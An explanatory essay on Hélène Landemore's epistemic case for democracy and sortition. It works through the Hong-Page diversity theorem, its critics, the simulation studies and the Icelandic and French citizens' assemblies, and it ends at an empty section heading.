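# Hélène Landemore's epistemic and open democracy, and her case for citizens' assemblies on AI

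## Why many heads might decide better than a few experts

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, argued in *Democratic Reason* (2012) that large and inclusive groups of citizens can make better political decisions than small groups of experts. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she built on that claim to argue that ordinary citizens picked by lottery should do much of the lawmaking that elected politicians do now. Since then her work has turned partly to artificial intelligence. Her website says she advised OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme in 2023, and she now argues that citizens picked by lottery should help to govern the technology.

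Many defenders of democracy appeal to fairness, arguing that people deserve an equal say in the decisions that bind them, however those decisions turn out. Epistemic democrats argue that democracy is justified at least partly because it tends to reach better decisions. This assumes that some decisions are better than others by a standard independent of the vote, such as whether a country avoids famine or war.

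If some answers to political questions are better than others, then presumably some people know more about them, and perhaps those people should rule. This position is called epistocracy, which means rule by the more knowledgeable or voting weighted by knowledge. Plato wanted philosophers in charge, and the philosopher Jason Brennan has more recently defended tying the right to vote to a test of knowledge. David Estlund, another epistemic democrat, answers that other citizens could reasonably object to anybody's claim to be the expert, and he claims only that democracy does better than a coin toss. Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, goes further and argues that for most political questions, the group as a whole is a more reliable knower than any part of it that one could pick out beforehand.

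### The argument of *Democratic Reason*

Her case for this has four steps.

1. Politics is uncertain. Nobody can list today the problems a country will face over the next several years, so nobody knows in advance whose way of thinking will turn out to be useful.
2. When a group works on a hard problem, its cognitive diversity (difference in how people see problems, search for solutions and make predictions) matters more than the average ability of its members.
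3. Since nobody can tell which kind of diversity the next problem will call for, the cheapest way to have it is to include everyone.
4. Deliberation filters out bad input, and majority rule settles what remains.

A critical paper, *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016), quotes the conclusion on the book's third page that democracy is likely to be a better procedure than any non-democratic one, including rule by a council of experts or a benevolent dictator.

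This claim is about a model, and Landemore (2012) calls her case for it purely a priori in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*. She leaves open how far real democracies satisfy the model's assumptions. She also holds fixed the cost of communication, the time available and the amount of conflict over values, among other things. She uses "cognitive diversity" to mean differences in how people think when they want roughly the same thing, since conflicting goals would hinder the group.

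The argument depends heavily on the uncertainty in step 1. Landemore grants that if an assembly knew an economic crisis would take up its whole term, it would do better to fill its seats with economists of rival schools. But it may face a war instead, and economists who disagree about economics may well think alike about everything else. She finds the same idea in the Sophist Protagoras, who explained to Socrates why the Athenian assembly let only the relevant craftsmen speak about building a warship but let anyone speak about the public good. Some political questions are surely more like building a warship, and for those this step gives no reason to prefer the crowd.

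Landemore's favourite example of diversity helping a group solve a problem comes from Wooster Square, a neighbourhood in New Haven, where residents wanted to stop the muggings on a bridge that leads downtown. The police posted a car at the corner, which helped only while the car was there. At a later meeting, somebody suggested lighting the bridge. A city technician explained that a high-voltage system underneath made electric lamps difficult, and somebody else asked about solar lamps. The city's accountant said there was no money for them, and another participant thought of federal stimulus funds. The city put up three solar lamps for $40,000, and by November 2010 nobody had reported another mugging there.

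Landemore takes the story to show non-experts doing better than the experts, by whom she means the police. It seems closer to showing that a mix of residents and several kinds of specialist did better than the police. The group included a technician and an accountant, and without them the residents might have asked for lamps that the city could neither wire nor pay for. One bridge is also weak evidence about crime, and she allows that whether the lamps worked will become clear only in the long run.

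### How diversity can beat ability

Step 2 rests on work by Lu Hong, an economist, and Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan. In *Making the Difference*, Page (2007) recalls that he found the result while playing with a computer model. His simulated problem solvers saw a hard problem in different ways and searched for answers by different methods. Groups drawn at random almost always did better than groups of the best individual performers. He and Hong then looked for conditions that would guarantee this, and published them in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). The result is now called the Diversity Trumps Ability theorem.

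In Hong and Page's model, a problem has a set of possible solutions, each with a value. A solver is a rule that takes any solution as a starting point and returns one that is at least as good. A solver is at a local optimum when it can't find an improvement even though a better solution exists. (Hong and Page also count the best solution, the global optimum, as a local optimum that all solvers share.) Landemore (2018), in *What Does It Mean to Take Diversity Seriously?*, uses the common image of a landscape where height represents value. A group of similar, very bright people can end up together on a high peak that is not the highest. Solvers in a group take turns. When one gets stuck, another starts from that solution, and the group stops when no member can improve on it. A solver's ability is the average value it reaches over all possible starting points.

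In her 2012 article on deliberation, Landemore states four conditions for the theorem, all of which she thinks fairly reasonable:

- The problem is difficult. Nobody needs a group for an easy one.
- The solvers are all relatively smart, or at least "not too dumb". She explains this as a requirement that their local optima not be too low, since otherwise the group could get stuck far from the best solution.
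- The solvers think differently enough that the global optimum is the only local optimum they all have in common. So wherever one of them is stuck short of the best, another can move.
- The pool of potential solvers is large, and the group drawn from it has more than a handful of members.

The pool of people to choose from must be large. Page notes that if only fifteen people are available, the best ten will necessarily be diverse, and they should beat a random ten.

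Landemore separately mentions one more assumption, that anyone can judge a proposed solution accurately and with little effort. Members of the group may not think of the best answer, but they recognise it when somebody else suggests it. This is plausible enough for solar lamps on a bridge, but harder to accept for a pension reform whose effects take thirty years to appear.

These are informal statements of a technical result, and *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) faults the versions written for democratic theorists as inaccurate. The mechanism itself is simple, though, and the clearest small example of it comes from a severe critic. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, takes four solutions, *a* to *d*, and three solvers:

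| Start | Value | Solver 1 goes to | Solver 2 goes to | Solver 3 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1/4 | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* | 1/2 | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | 3/4 | *d* | *c* | *c* |
| *d* | 1 | *d* | *d* | *d* |

Solver 1 gets stuck at *b*, solver 2 at *a* and *c*, and solver 3 at *b* and *c*. The only place where all three stop is *d*, so the diversity condition holds. The next table shows the value each solver or team reaches from each starting point.

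| Team | From *a* | From *b* | From *c* | From *d* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Solver 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 11/16 |
| Solver 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 11/16 |
| Two copies of solver 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Solvers 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Solvers 2 and 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 13/16 |
| Solvers 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

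Solver 1 is the best individual, but adding a second copy of it doesn't help because both get stuck in the same place. Solver 2 scores lower and cannot move from *a* on its own, yet together the two solvers always reach the top. Starting from *a*, solver 1 moves to *b*, solver 2 moves from there to *c*, and solver 1 finishes at *d*.

However, diversity helps only when one solver can find an improvement where the others are stuck. Solver 3 also differs from solver 1 but adds nothing to it, because solver 3 cannot improve on *b*, the only place where solver 1 gets stuck.

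The theorem compares teams drawn from a pool that contains many copies of each solver. Once the pool is large enough, its top scorers are all copies of solver 1, and a team of them averages 3/4. A random team does better if it contains both solver 1 and solver 2. If each draw is equally likely to produce any of the three solvers, a team of ten contains both about 97 percent of the time. So the experts lose because they are all alike, which results from how Hong and Page set up the comparison. Many of the objections start with that setup.

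Romaniega also concludes from the example that a group without solver 1 cannot outperform solver 1. Whether this is true depends on what outperforming means. He defines performance as average value, and by the arithmetic above, solvers 2 and 3, the two weaker individuals, together average 13/16, which is more than solver 1's 12/16. His conclusion holds only if outperforming solver 1 means reaching the best solution from some start where solver 1 fails. Solver 1 fails from *a* and *b*, and from both, solvers 2 and 3 get only as far as *c*. On the more natural reading, which is average value, his example contains a small case of what Hong and Page had in mind, with two mediocre solvers beating the best one without its help.

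### Deliberation and the vote

In the Hong and Page model, no solver makes a solution worse, so an extra member can do no harm. Landemore applies this to politics. In her 2021 debate with Brennan, which Romaniega quotes, she writes that one more uninformed voice may delay the conclusion of a deliberation but will not pollute it. She illustrates this in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few* with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a single doubtful juror starts a discussion that persuades the other eleven to switch from guilty to not guilty. Discussion can also move a real jury from not guilty to guilty. Landemore assumes that good arguments drive out bad ones in deliberation, and the model cannot support this because the same assumption is built into it.

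Landemore accepts that deliberation seldom ends in unanimity, so the group eventually has to vote. The older argument for trusting a majority is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that one of two options is right and that each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of picking it. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority among three voters is right about 65 percent of the time, and the majority among 101 is right about 98 percent of the time. But if voters are more often wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority among 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

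Landemore prefers an account that does not need enormous numbers of voters, and takes it from Hong and Page. Their Diversity Prediction Theorem concerns a group whose members each guess some quantity and whose collective guess is the average:

crowd error = average individual error − diversity of predictions

The crowd error is the squared distance between the average guess and the truth. Each individual error is the squared distance between one guess and the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance between each guess and the average guess. Suppose the true value is 10 and two people guess 6 and 16. Their average is 11, so the crowd error is 1. The individual errors are 16 and 36, which average 26. Each guess is 5 away from 11, so diversity is 25. The crowd error therefore equals the average individual error minus diversity (1 = 26 − 25).

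The equation always holds, so the crowd's error is never larger than the average individual error. Landemore reads it as showing that in voting, diversity matters just as much as ability. But Romaniega points out that both terms depend on the same guesses, so one cannot normally raise diversity without changing the average individual error too. If the guess of 16 becomes 20, diversity rises from 25 to 49, but the average individual error rises from 26 to 58, and the crowd's error rises from 1 to 9. Diversity helps when people err in different directions, so that their mistakes cancel. Landemore's own example is an election in which some voters judge the candidates on social policy and others on the economy, and so tend to go wrong about different things. The equation also applies to averages of numbers, so it does not directly describe a majority vote between two bills, which is not an average.

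Landemore concedes that every version of the argument fails if most voters share a bias. Majority rule would then amplify the mistake, and the group could decide worse than one citizen picked at random. She replies that this would require both poor individual judgement and little diversity, a combination she considers unlikely in a liberal society that encourages dissent.

### Numbers Trump Ability

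Hong and Page's results are about diverse groups. Landemore herself extends the argument to large groups, in a claim she calls Numbers Trump Ability. She argues that, other things being equal, the number of people in a problem-solving group matters most to its competence, and their individual ability matters less, provided that ability stays above some threshold. In a later statement, which Romaniega quotes, she argues that when nobody knows what political problems will arise, including everyone is the "cheapest" way to achieve cognitive diversity.

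She argues that people differ in their native abilities and experiences, so each new member is likely to bring a new way of thinking. Twelve people are more cognitively diverse than one, 43 more than twelve, and 500 more than 43. Selecting members for ability reduces this diversity, because people who went to the same schools and entered the same trades tend to think alike. She would therefore accept somewhat lower average ability in exchange for a larger group.

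Landemore admits that diversity will not always grow with numbers, but she finds it more plausible to assume that it does than that smaller groups are more diverse. A sceptic could reply that diversity might rise quickly at first and then hardly at all. In the example with three solvers, a team of ten nearly always has the two members it needs, so adding a thousand more would help very little. Real political problems presumably call for many more ways of thinking than that, though nobody knows how many. Page's fourth condition also requires only that the group have more than a handful of members. The argument looks strong for going from five decision makers to a few hundred, but much weaker for going from a few hundred to everybody. Landemore thinks deliberation among millions of people would be chaos, and where a group has to be small, she would fill it by lot to preserve the diversity of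 the whole.

Numbers Trump Ability is an informal argument that Landemore proposed as a generalisation of Hong and Page's result. In *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai (2024) acknowledge that neither Landemore nor Hong and Page have given a formal mathematical proof of it.

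## What critics found in the mathematics, and Landemore's replies

Landemore's case for large numbers starts from the claim that diversity matters more than ability, and her mathematical critics have mostly attacked that claim. The best-known attack is *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) by Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis. She argued that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected, and that their simulation is about randomness rather than diversity. These objections are separate, and not all of them succeed.

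### Missing assumptions

Thompson's counterexample has four solutions, two of which tie in value:

| Start | Value | Solver 1 goes to | Solver 2 goes to | Solver 3 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | *d* | *c* | *b* |
| *b* | 2 | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | 2 | *c* | *c* | *b* |
| *d* | 3 | *d* | *d* | *d* |

These solvers meet all the conditions Hong and Page stated. Each sometimes fails, solver 1 is the best on average (5/2 against 9/4 for each of the others), and at every solution other than *d* at least one of them moves. But from *b*, solver 2 moves to *c*, which is worth no more, and solver 3 moves back to *b*. The group never reaches *d* from there, so the three together do no better than solver 1 alone.

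The theorem holds again if no two solutions have the same value, or if somebody can always find a strictly better one. Page replied that his book already required the second condition. Romaniega disputes this, but the book explains the condition as meaning that some solver can find an improvement, which supports Page. The economist Daniel Kuehn thought a tie-breaking rule would be enough, since shoppers who are indifferent between an apple and an orange still manage to buy one. Romaniega is right that it would not be enough, because choosing between *b* and *c* doesn't get anyone to *d*. Still, the theorem is easy to repair, and this objection does little to weaken Landemore's argument.

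The assumption that a second copy of a solver adds nothing is a more serious problem for Landemore's argument. Thompson remarks that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, while ten people are unlikely to. Romaniega asks whether anyone with a very hard mathematical problem would be just as happy with one Terence Tao as with a hundred. Hong and Page say that identical experts are an artefact of the simple version of their theorem, and that in the general version the best solvers are only similar. But Romaniega says they get this similarity by assuming that the best solvers cluster around the top one.

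Hong and Page introduce their result with an employer who tests 1,000 applicants and could hire either the twenty who scored highest after the top scorer or twenty people at random. Their theorem doesn't compare those two groups. It allows repeated copies of the same person, but real high scorers are different people. Without the copies, the best group might contain all the variety it needs. Brennan makes the related point that Page tends to treat experts as if they all had the same model of the world, so his work may be a better argument for many diverse experts. Landemore argues that people selected for ability tend to think alike, but that is an empirical claim that the theorem doesn't support.

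According to Landemore and Sakai's 2024 conference draft, *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* finds the theorem irrelevant to choices between two options. The reason is easy to reconstruct. With only two options, the difficulty condition requires every solver to be stuck on the worse one, while the diversity condition requires some solver to leave it, so the two conditions can't both hold. The theorem therefore cannot apply to the jury in *Twelve Angry Men*, or to a discussion of whether to pass or reject a bill.

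### Is the theorem trivial?

Romaniega reduces the proof to a few lines. Because the problem is difficult, the best solver gets stuck before reaching the best solution from at least one starting point. Because the solvers are diverse, another solver can improve on that point. No solver makes a solution worse, so the two together do better than the best solver alone. Hong and Page use probability theory only to ensure that a large enough random group contains both solvers and that the top group contains only copies of the best one.

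Landemore and Sakai accept that the premises already contain the conclusion, but answer that this is true of every theorem. They say that people still find the Condorcet jury theorem surprising, and that most people would also expect a team of top performers to win. Romaniega thinks the comparison is unfair to Condorcet, because nobody could see his result without doing the mathematics.

Landemore and Sakai seem right that an easy proof is no objection to a theorem. But the short proof shows how much would have to be true of politics for the theorem to apply. Romaniega points out that under the same conditions a large enough random group always finds the best solution, and all its members agree on it. Landemore writes that deliberation rarely produces unanimity, so at least one of the conditions must usually fail.

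To show how much depends on the choice of premises, Romaniega proves an opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity. He drops the copies and allows disagreement, so the discussion stops when one member undoes another's proposal. In his ability group, nobody makes a solution worse, and at each point where they don't all know the answer, only one member offers anything new. In his diversity group, members can move from almost any point to any better one, but a single member makes the solution worse at a single point. The ability group always reaches the best solution, while the diversity group sometimes ends in deadlock.

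This is poor evidence that ability matters more in real groups, and Romaniega doesn't offer it as such. The diversity group may lose by a tiny margin, and only because one reversal ends the discussion. His ability group also needs members who can help each other when stuck. However, the theorem weakens Landemore's claim that one more uninformed voice can only delay a deliberation, since one member's mistake can keep the group from the best solution. A later article, *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, concludes more modestly that diversity doesn't really trump ability, but that the theorem helps to explain when people can and can't take over from one another, like runners in a relay.

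### Diversity or randomness

Hong and Page's simulation compares groups of distinct solvers, so the objection about copies does not apply to it. It has 2,000 points on a ring, each with a random value. A solver is a list of three different step sizes. In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018) describe a solver with steps of 3, 8 and 2 that starts at point 1987. It checks point 1990, which has a lower value, and then 1995, which has a higher one, so it moves there. None of its steps from 1995 leads to a higher value, so it stops. If steps can be as long as 20, there are 6,840 possible solvers. Hong and Page found that ten random solvers usually beat the ten best.

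The theorem can't explain this result, as Thompson noticed, because the simulation breaks the theorem's conditions. Every solver that reaches the second-highest point gets stuck there unless the highest point is within the next twenty steps. With 2,000 random points, the highest point is outside that range about 99 percent of the time. The simulation is therefore separate evidence, and how well it supports Landemore depends on why the random groups won.

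Hong and Page thought the random groups won because they were more diverse. They measured diversity by comparing solvers position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different. Thompson reasoned that if this kind of diversity caused the success, maximally diverse groups should do best. She built such groups of ten, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She wrote that one might as well conclude that randomness trumps diversity.

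The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2018, and Landemore and Sakai think his reply settles the matter. The solvers (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) use the same steps, so they get stuck in the same places. A group can score the maximum on Hong and Page's measure with only about 60 percent of the available step sizes. Singer instead measured diversity as the share of available steps that at least one member has. This share explains the success of random groups much better, and groups with a high enough share beat random ones. Holman and colleagues, who include Singer, also found that a group built to cover as many steps as possible beat every other group on the original ring.

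Singer's reply looks convincing. Random selection works in the simulation because it tends to bring in many different steps. But Thompson was right that Hong and Page's measure could not show this.

### Shared errors and conflicting values

Landemore's account of voting also has a problem, because more diversity does not necessarily reduce a crowd's error. Individual errors can grow by the same amount. If the two guesses of 6 and 16 around a true value of 10 become 4 and 18, diversity rises from 25 to 49, but the average individual error rises from 26 to 50, and the crowd's error stays at 1. Page himself has written that choosing the most diverse team of forecasters makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate one.

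Brennan's main complaint is about actual voters. He cites evidence that their errors are systematic, so they lean the same way and don't cancel out. He also believes the average voter is right less than half the time, in which case Condorcet's theorem counts against democracy. The political scientist Paul Quirk objects to the evidence from computer simulations. He thinks they favour diversity from the start and that we can learn essentially nothing from them about decisions in real political settings.

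Landemore answered both in 2014. She wrote that she was comparing simplified regimes that differ only in how many people decide, and that she did not consider the evidence on voter ignorance essential to her core claim. In a 2021 text that Romaniega quotes, she adds that even if her argument fails to explain how actual democracies work, it can serve as a benchmark for finding out what is wrong with them. This is a fair defence of using models, but it is also a large concession, because a benchmark cannot show that a real assembly of citizens would decide better than a real council of experts, which is what Brennan doubts.

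Landemore and Brennan are closer on institutions than on models. In her *Response to Brennan*, Landemore notes that he concedes that democracy is still the best regime around and that deliberation among randomly selected citizens is part of the remedy. But he also proposes having such citizens design a questionnaire and then weighting each person's vote by their answers, which she considers too elitist and unlikely to work.

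Another difficulty is that everyone in the model judges solutions by the same measure. Romaniega notes that political philosophers such as John Rawls and Gerald Gaus expect reasonable people to go on disagreeing about values. If members rank solutions differently, a change that one member considers an improvement may seem worse to another, and the group may cycle through the same solutions without settling on one. Landemore's argument leaves out such conflicts, but in 2014 she said she was working on a more complex model that would include them, along with strategic behaviour.

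Landemore gave a more concrete defence of the assumption that people recognise a better solution once somebody proposes it. She cited the Wason task, a logic puzzle that people typically get wrong 90 percent of the time, but whose right answer they recognise 95 percent of the time when somebody explains it. That is good evidence about puzzles with a provable answer, but few political questions have one. Benson (2021) similarly argues in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* that Landemore's approach underestimates the complexity of political problems.

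Someone can accept the model without concluding that democracy is best. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* argues that Hong and Page's results suggest at least some non-democratic alternatives would do better. The theorem favours groups whose members are both diverse and reasonably able, and a council drawn by lot from people who have passed a test might fit that description better than the whole electorate. Romaniega similarly rewrites Numbers Trump Ability so that it supports including everyone above a threshold of ability, which is a form of epistocracy.

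Landemore replies that an epistocracy will sooner or later miss the voices it excluded, and that the harm could be huge even if the probability is low. Romaniega answers that the same uncertainty applies to ability, since nobody knows which of the included members will lead the group astray. Neither has an estimate of the size of these risks, and the mathematics can't supply one.

### Predictable and unpredictable issues

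Researchers can test whether the best solvers in the simulation count as experts. An expert should do well on new problems of a familiar kind. Holman and colleagues split the ring in half and found that a solver's performance on one half explained only 1 percent of the variation in performance on the other, so the best performers had mostly been lucky. They compare these solvers to wine judges at a California competition. Only about 10 percent of the judges rated the same wine consistently in a given year, and consistency one year did not predict consistency the next.

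They then smoothed the ring by giving random values to only some points and filling in the points between. This made past success a guide to future success. With the slightest smoothing, performance on one half explained about 60 percent of the variation on the other, and with more smoothing it explained at least 85 percent. Random groups of nine kept their lead over solvers with this real skill until the random values were about five points apart on average. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues, an overlapping team, report the same sensitivity and advise against reading such results too broadly.

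The form of discussion matters too. The solvers described so far take turns, as in a relay. In a tournament, they all search from the same point, and the group moves to the best solution anyone found. Diverse groups then keep their advantage on smoother rings, at least when they have nine members and enough different steps to choose from. In groups of three, experts do better almost everywhere.

Landemore and Sakai set out to review all of this work. They screened 2,662 records that cite Hong and Page's paper or Page's book, and ended with the original study and ten replications or mathematical analyses. Their findings on groups of top performers and randomly drawn groups come to this:

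| How predictable the issue is | Relay | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Diversity ahead | Diversity ahead |
| Moderate | Level, or ability slightly ahead | Diversity slightly ahead, or mixed results |
| High | Ability ahead | Level, or ability ahead |

Holman and colleagues also tested groups that mixed experts with random members, and these did best on moderately and highly predictable issues. The best group of nine had seven or eight experts and one or two random members in a relay, but was closer to half and half in a tournament. Adding one expert to an otherwise random group never made it noticeably worse, at any level of smoothness.

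All the simulation studies found that diverse groups did better on unpredictable issues, except in one of the models built by Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski. That binary string model represents solutions as strings of zeros and ones. The ablest group won when the starting point and the order of methods were fixed, and neither group had an advantage when starting points were random. This exception deserves some weight because, as Reijula and Kuorikoski say, Hong and Page's simulation can be seen as a simplified version of the model. The agreement among the other studies is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because four of the seven later simulation studies come from overlapping teams and a fifth builds on Singer's model.

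These results considerably narrow Landemore's 2012 claim that democracy is likely to beat any non-democratic procedure. In the draft, she and Sakai would leave unpredictable issues to ordinary citizens, give experts more power as issues become more predictable, and use mixed groups in between. They write that Brennan and Landemore may each be partly right, about different kinds of issue.

Somebody then has to decide which issues are predictable. Landemore and Sakai suggest, as a crude measure, an index of how often newspaper articles on a policy area mention uncertainty. On this index, health care and welfare programmes would go to citizens, and monetary policy and national security to experts. This is strange, because war is one of Landemore's own examples of what an assembly can't foresee. The index also measures how often journalists write about uncertainty, not whether past success on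 a problem is a guide to the next one. If experts did the sorting, they could keep important questions for themselves. Landemore allowed in 2014 that a democracy may choose to hand a question to experts, which suggests that citizens would do the sorting. But they would then have to judge how predictable an issue is before they know much about it.

### Real groups and larger numbers

Tests on real people are much rarer than simulations. Landemore and Sakai cite a 2021 study by Aminpour and colleagues on pooling local knowledge about complex problems, and report that its data from diverse stakeholders supported the theorem's conclusion. This is encouraging, but stakeholders with first-hand knowledge of a problem are not a random sample of citizens. The draft also mentions committees of two Brussels parliaments, in which 45 citizens chosen by lot sit with 15 members of parliament. The existence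 of these mixed groups is not evidence that they decide better than other committees.

Numbers Trump Ability, which Landemore never formalised or tested, has even less support, although she and Sakai do find some indirect evidence for it. In one of Reijula and Kuorikoski's models, top performers duplicate each other's methods more as a group grows, while random groups come closer to including every method in the pool. On the original ring, Holman and colleagues found that replacing top performers with random solvers improved a group even as its average ability fell, but the gains levelled off at about six random members out of nine. In the binary string model, each new member often adds more than the last in groups of up to eight, but this becomes less likely as the group grows.

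The groups in all these comparisons have at most twenty members, so the results are hardly evidence about assemblies of hundreds, let alone whole electorates. A separate 2018 simulation study by Grim and colleagues counts against including everybody directly. They divided a population into subgroups whose representatives took their subgroups' results to a higher body, and this arrangement did better than direct participation.

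## Representation by lot in Open Democracy

Millions of people can't deliberate together, so a smaller group has to do it for them. Landemore would choose its members by lottery, a method called sortition. She argued for this in the 2012 article in which she proposed Numbers Trump Ability, and it became the centre of *Open Democracy* eight years later.

Landemore objects that elections select people who resemble each other. They have historically favoured the rich and the educated, and the people who run for office probably also share a personality type. Quotas for women or ethnic minorities might still leave people of that type in charge. A lottery roughly preserves the population's mix of ways of thinking, though it doesn't raise the members' average ability. She would also replace members regularly, because people who govern together for a long time end up thinking alike.

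In her 2018 essay on diversity, Landemore adds that elections reward partisanship, which she regards as a refusal to take the other side's arguments seriously. The political theorists Jonathan White and Lea Ypi defend parties because they think only committed partisans have the energy to put competing arguments before a large public. Landemore replies that ancient Athens managed without parties, and that Emmanuel Macron's new movement beat all of France's established parties. But she concedes in a footnote that the movement became something like a party, which makes it a weak example.

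All this assumes that average citizens are competent enough for diversity to help. Landemore cites the Deliberative Polls of the political scientist James Fishkin, in which a random sample of people read briefing material, question experts and discuss an issue for a day or two. They come out better informed, but this doesn't tell us whether they would decide better than politicians. A 2021 study by Suiter and colleagues, which Landemore cites in a 2022 symposium on *Open Democracy*, compares the two groups more directly. It found that an Irish citizens' assembly on abortion deliberated better than a parliamentary committee on the same subject. This is still only indirect evidence that citizens would make better decisions.

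### What a random sample contains

If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, one random draw misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* draws miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. So an assembly of *n* people includes at least one member of the group with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Group's share of the population | 150 members | 500 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
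| 5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 78% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 39% | 63% |

An assembly of 500 will almost certainly include any way of thinking that one person in a hundred has, even if nobody has named it. This is an advantage over quotas, which require somebody to list the relevant groups beforehand. But an assembly would need about 3,000 members to have a 95 percent chance of including a perspective held by one person in a thousand. One person with that perspective is enough in Hong and Page's model, but in a real assembly that person also has to speak up and persuade the others.

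The table assumes that everyone invited accepts. If members of the 1 percent group accept half as often as other people, the chance that an assembly of 150 includes at least one of them falls from 78 to 53 percent.

Organisers therefore use stratified selection. They invite many more people than they need, ask those who are willing about traits such as age, sex, region and education, and then draw members so that the assembly matches the population on those traits. Stratification can't correct for differences between willing and unwilling people who share those traits. It also fits awkwardly with Landemore's view that such categories are crude guides to how people think. She wrote in 2012 that, for some problems, the categories that matter might be animal lovers and librarians.

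### A legislature without elections

The central institution in Landemore's *Open Democracy* is the open mini-public. A mini-public is a group of citizens, chosen by lot and broadly representative of a population, who learn about an issue and deliberate on it. Landemore's would have between 150 and about a thousand members and sit for anything from a few days to a few years. It could take up any subject, set the agenda and make law. Citizens outside it could contribute through online platforms and would vote on central issues in referendums.

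She bases the system on five principles:

- Participation rights allow citizens to propose laws or call for a referendum on existing ones.
- Deliberation means that laws come out of an exchange of arguments among equals.
- Under the majoritarian principle, a majority settles what discussion leaves open.
- Democratic representation gives ordinary citizens an equal chance to become representatives.
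- Transparency lets everyone else see what the representatives are doing.

Elections are optional in Landemore's model. She wrote in 2022 that she could accept an elected executive if it were clearly subordinate to the legislature. She also expected actual reforms to produce hybrid systems, since elections are entrenched in most Western countries.

Landemore distinguishes several ways of becoming a representative. Under lottocratic representation, a lottery picks the members and they rotate, so everyone has the same chance of serving over time. Under self-selected representation, anyone who wants to can take part, as in the Athenian Assembly or in meetings where residents decide on part of a city's budget. The people who turn up are seldom typical, and Aristotle noticed that farmers rarely came. Under liquid representation, each voter can either vote on an issue or give the vote to anybody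 they trust. This makes it much easier to become a representative, but Landemore is wary of it because votes still go to people who stand out. She thinks a large democracy probably needs a combination of these, with priority given to the lottery.

Criticisms of the Diversity Trumps Ability theorem weaken only Landemore's claim that selecting representatives by lot leads to better decisions, so someone who rejects the theorem can still accept much of her case for lotteries. Unlike an election, a lottery gives every citizen an equal chance of office, regardless of which produces better laws. Landemore also grants that politics sometimes involves arbitrating between legitimate interests, with no right answer to find. An assembly that resembles the population is attractive in those cases too, because it represents the interests in proportion to how many people hold them.

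The argument from equality has its own weakness, because each person's equal chance of serving is tiny. In a country of 50 million adults, an assembly of 500 that changed every year would give each person about a 0.06 percent chance of serving in sixty years. More assemblies at more levels would improve the odds, but everybody gets to use a vote. In Mansbridge's symposium, the political theorist Peter Stone objects that Landemore has redefined popular rule as something individuals enjoy, with no important role for the people acting together. Landemore answers that the whole system needs referendums to be legitimate. On her account, then, a lottery can provide equality, but its authority depends partly on a mass vote.

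### Iceland and France

Many of the ideas in *Open Democracy* come from Iceland's attempt to write a new constitution between 2010 and 2013. A National Forum of about 950 people, selected largely at random, spent a day discussing what values the constitution should express. A council of 25 then wrote a draft and posted successive versions online for comment. In a 2012 advisory referendum, about two thirds of voters supported basing a new constitution on the draft, but parliament never adopted it.

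Landemore argues that Iceland's draft constitution was better than both the 1944 constitution and rival proposals by experts. Her theory depends on comparisons like this, but the 25 drafters were elected from more than 500 candidates rather than chosen at random. Parliament appointed them to the council after the Supreme Court annulled the election. Iceland is therefore better evidence for letting outsiders comment on a draft than for filling a legislature by lot.

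The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is a closer test. In 2019 and 2020, 150 citizens selected by lot looked for fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised to send their proposals to regulators, to parliament or to a referendum. Landemore, who observed the convention, called its members de facto legislators in *Politics Without Politicians*, a 2026 interview with Claudia Chwalisz. Chwalisz is a sympathetic interviewer, since she runs DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies and has Landemore as a founding advisor. "Legislators" seems too strong, because Landemore herself says that the convention could put things on the agenda but existing institutions kept the final say.

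Accounts differ widely on how many of its 149 proposals became law. Landemore wrote in 2022 that at least 25 percent had. In *Policy by the People*, a review of her latest book, the political scientist Ethan Porter writes that almost all did. Chwalisz cites research by a network on climate assemblies, which found that the vast majority entered legislation in some form. The differences presumably depend largely on when the proposals were counted and whether weakened versions were included. According to Porter, the members were very dissatisfied and believed that politicians had taken control away from them.

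A second convention, with 185 citizens by Porter's count, met from late 2022 to 2023 to consider whether France should change its rules on end-of-life care. About three quarters of its members supported allowing some form of assisted dying. The National Assembly passed a bill to that effect at first reading in May 2025. Landemore sat on the committee that governed this convention, so she writes about it as one of its organisers.

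### Deference and accountability

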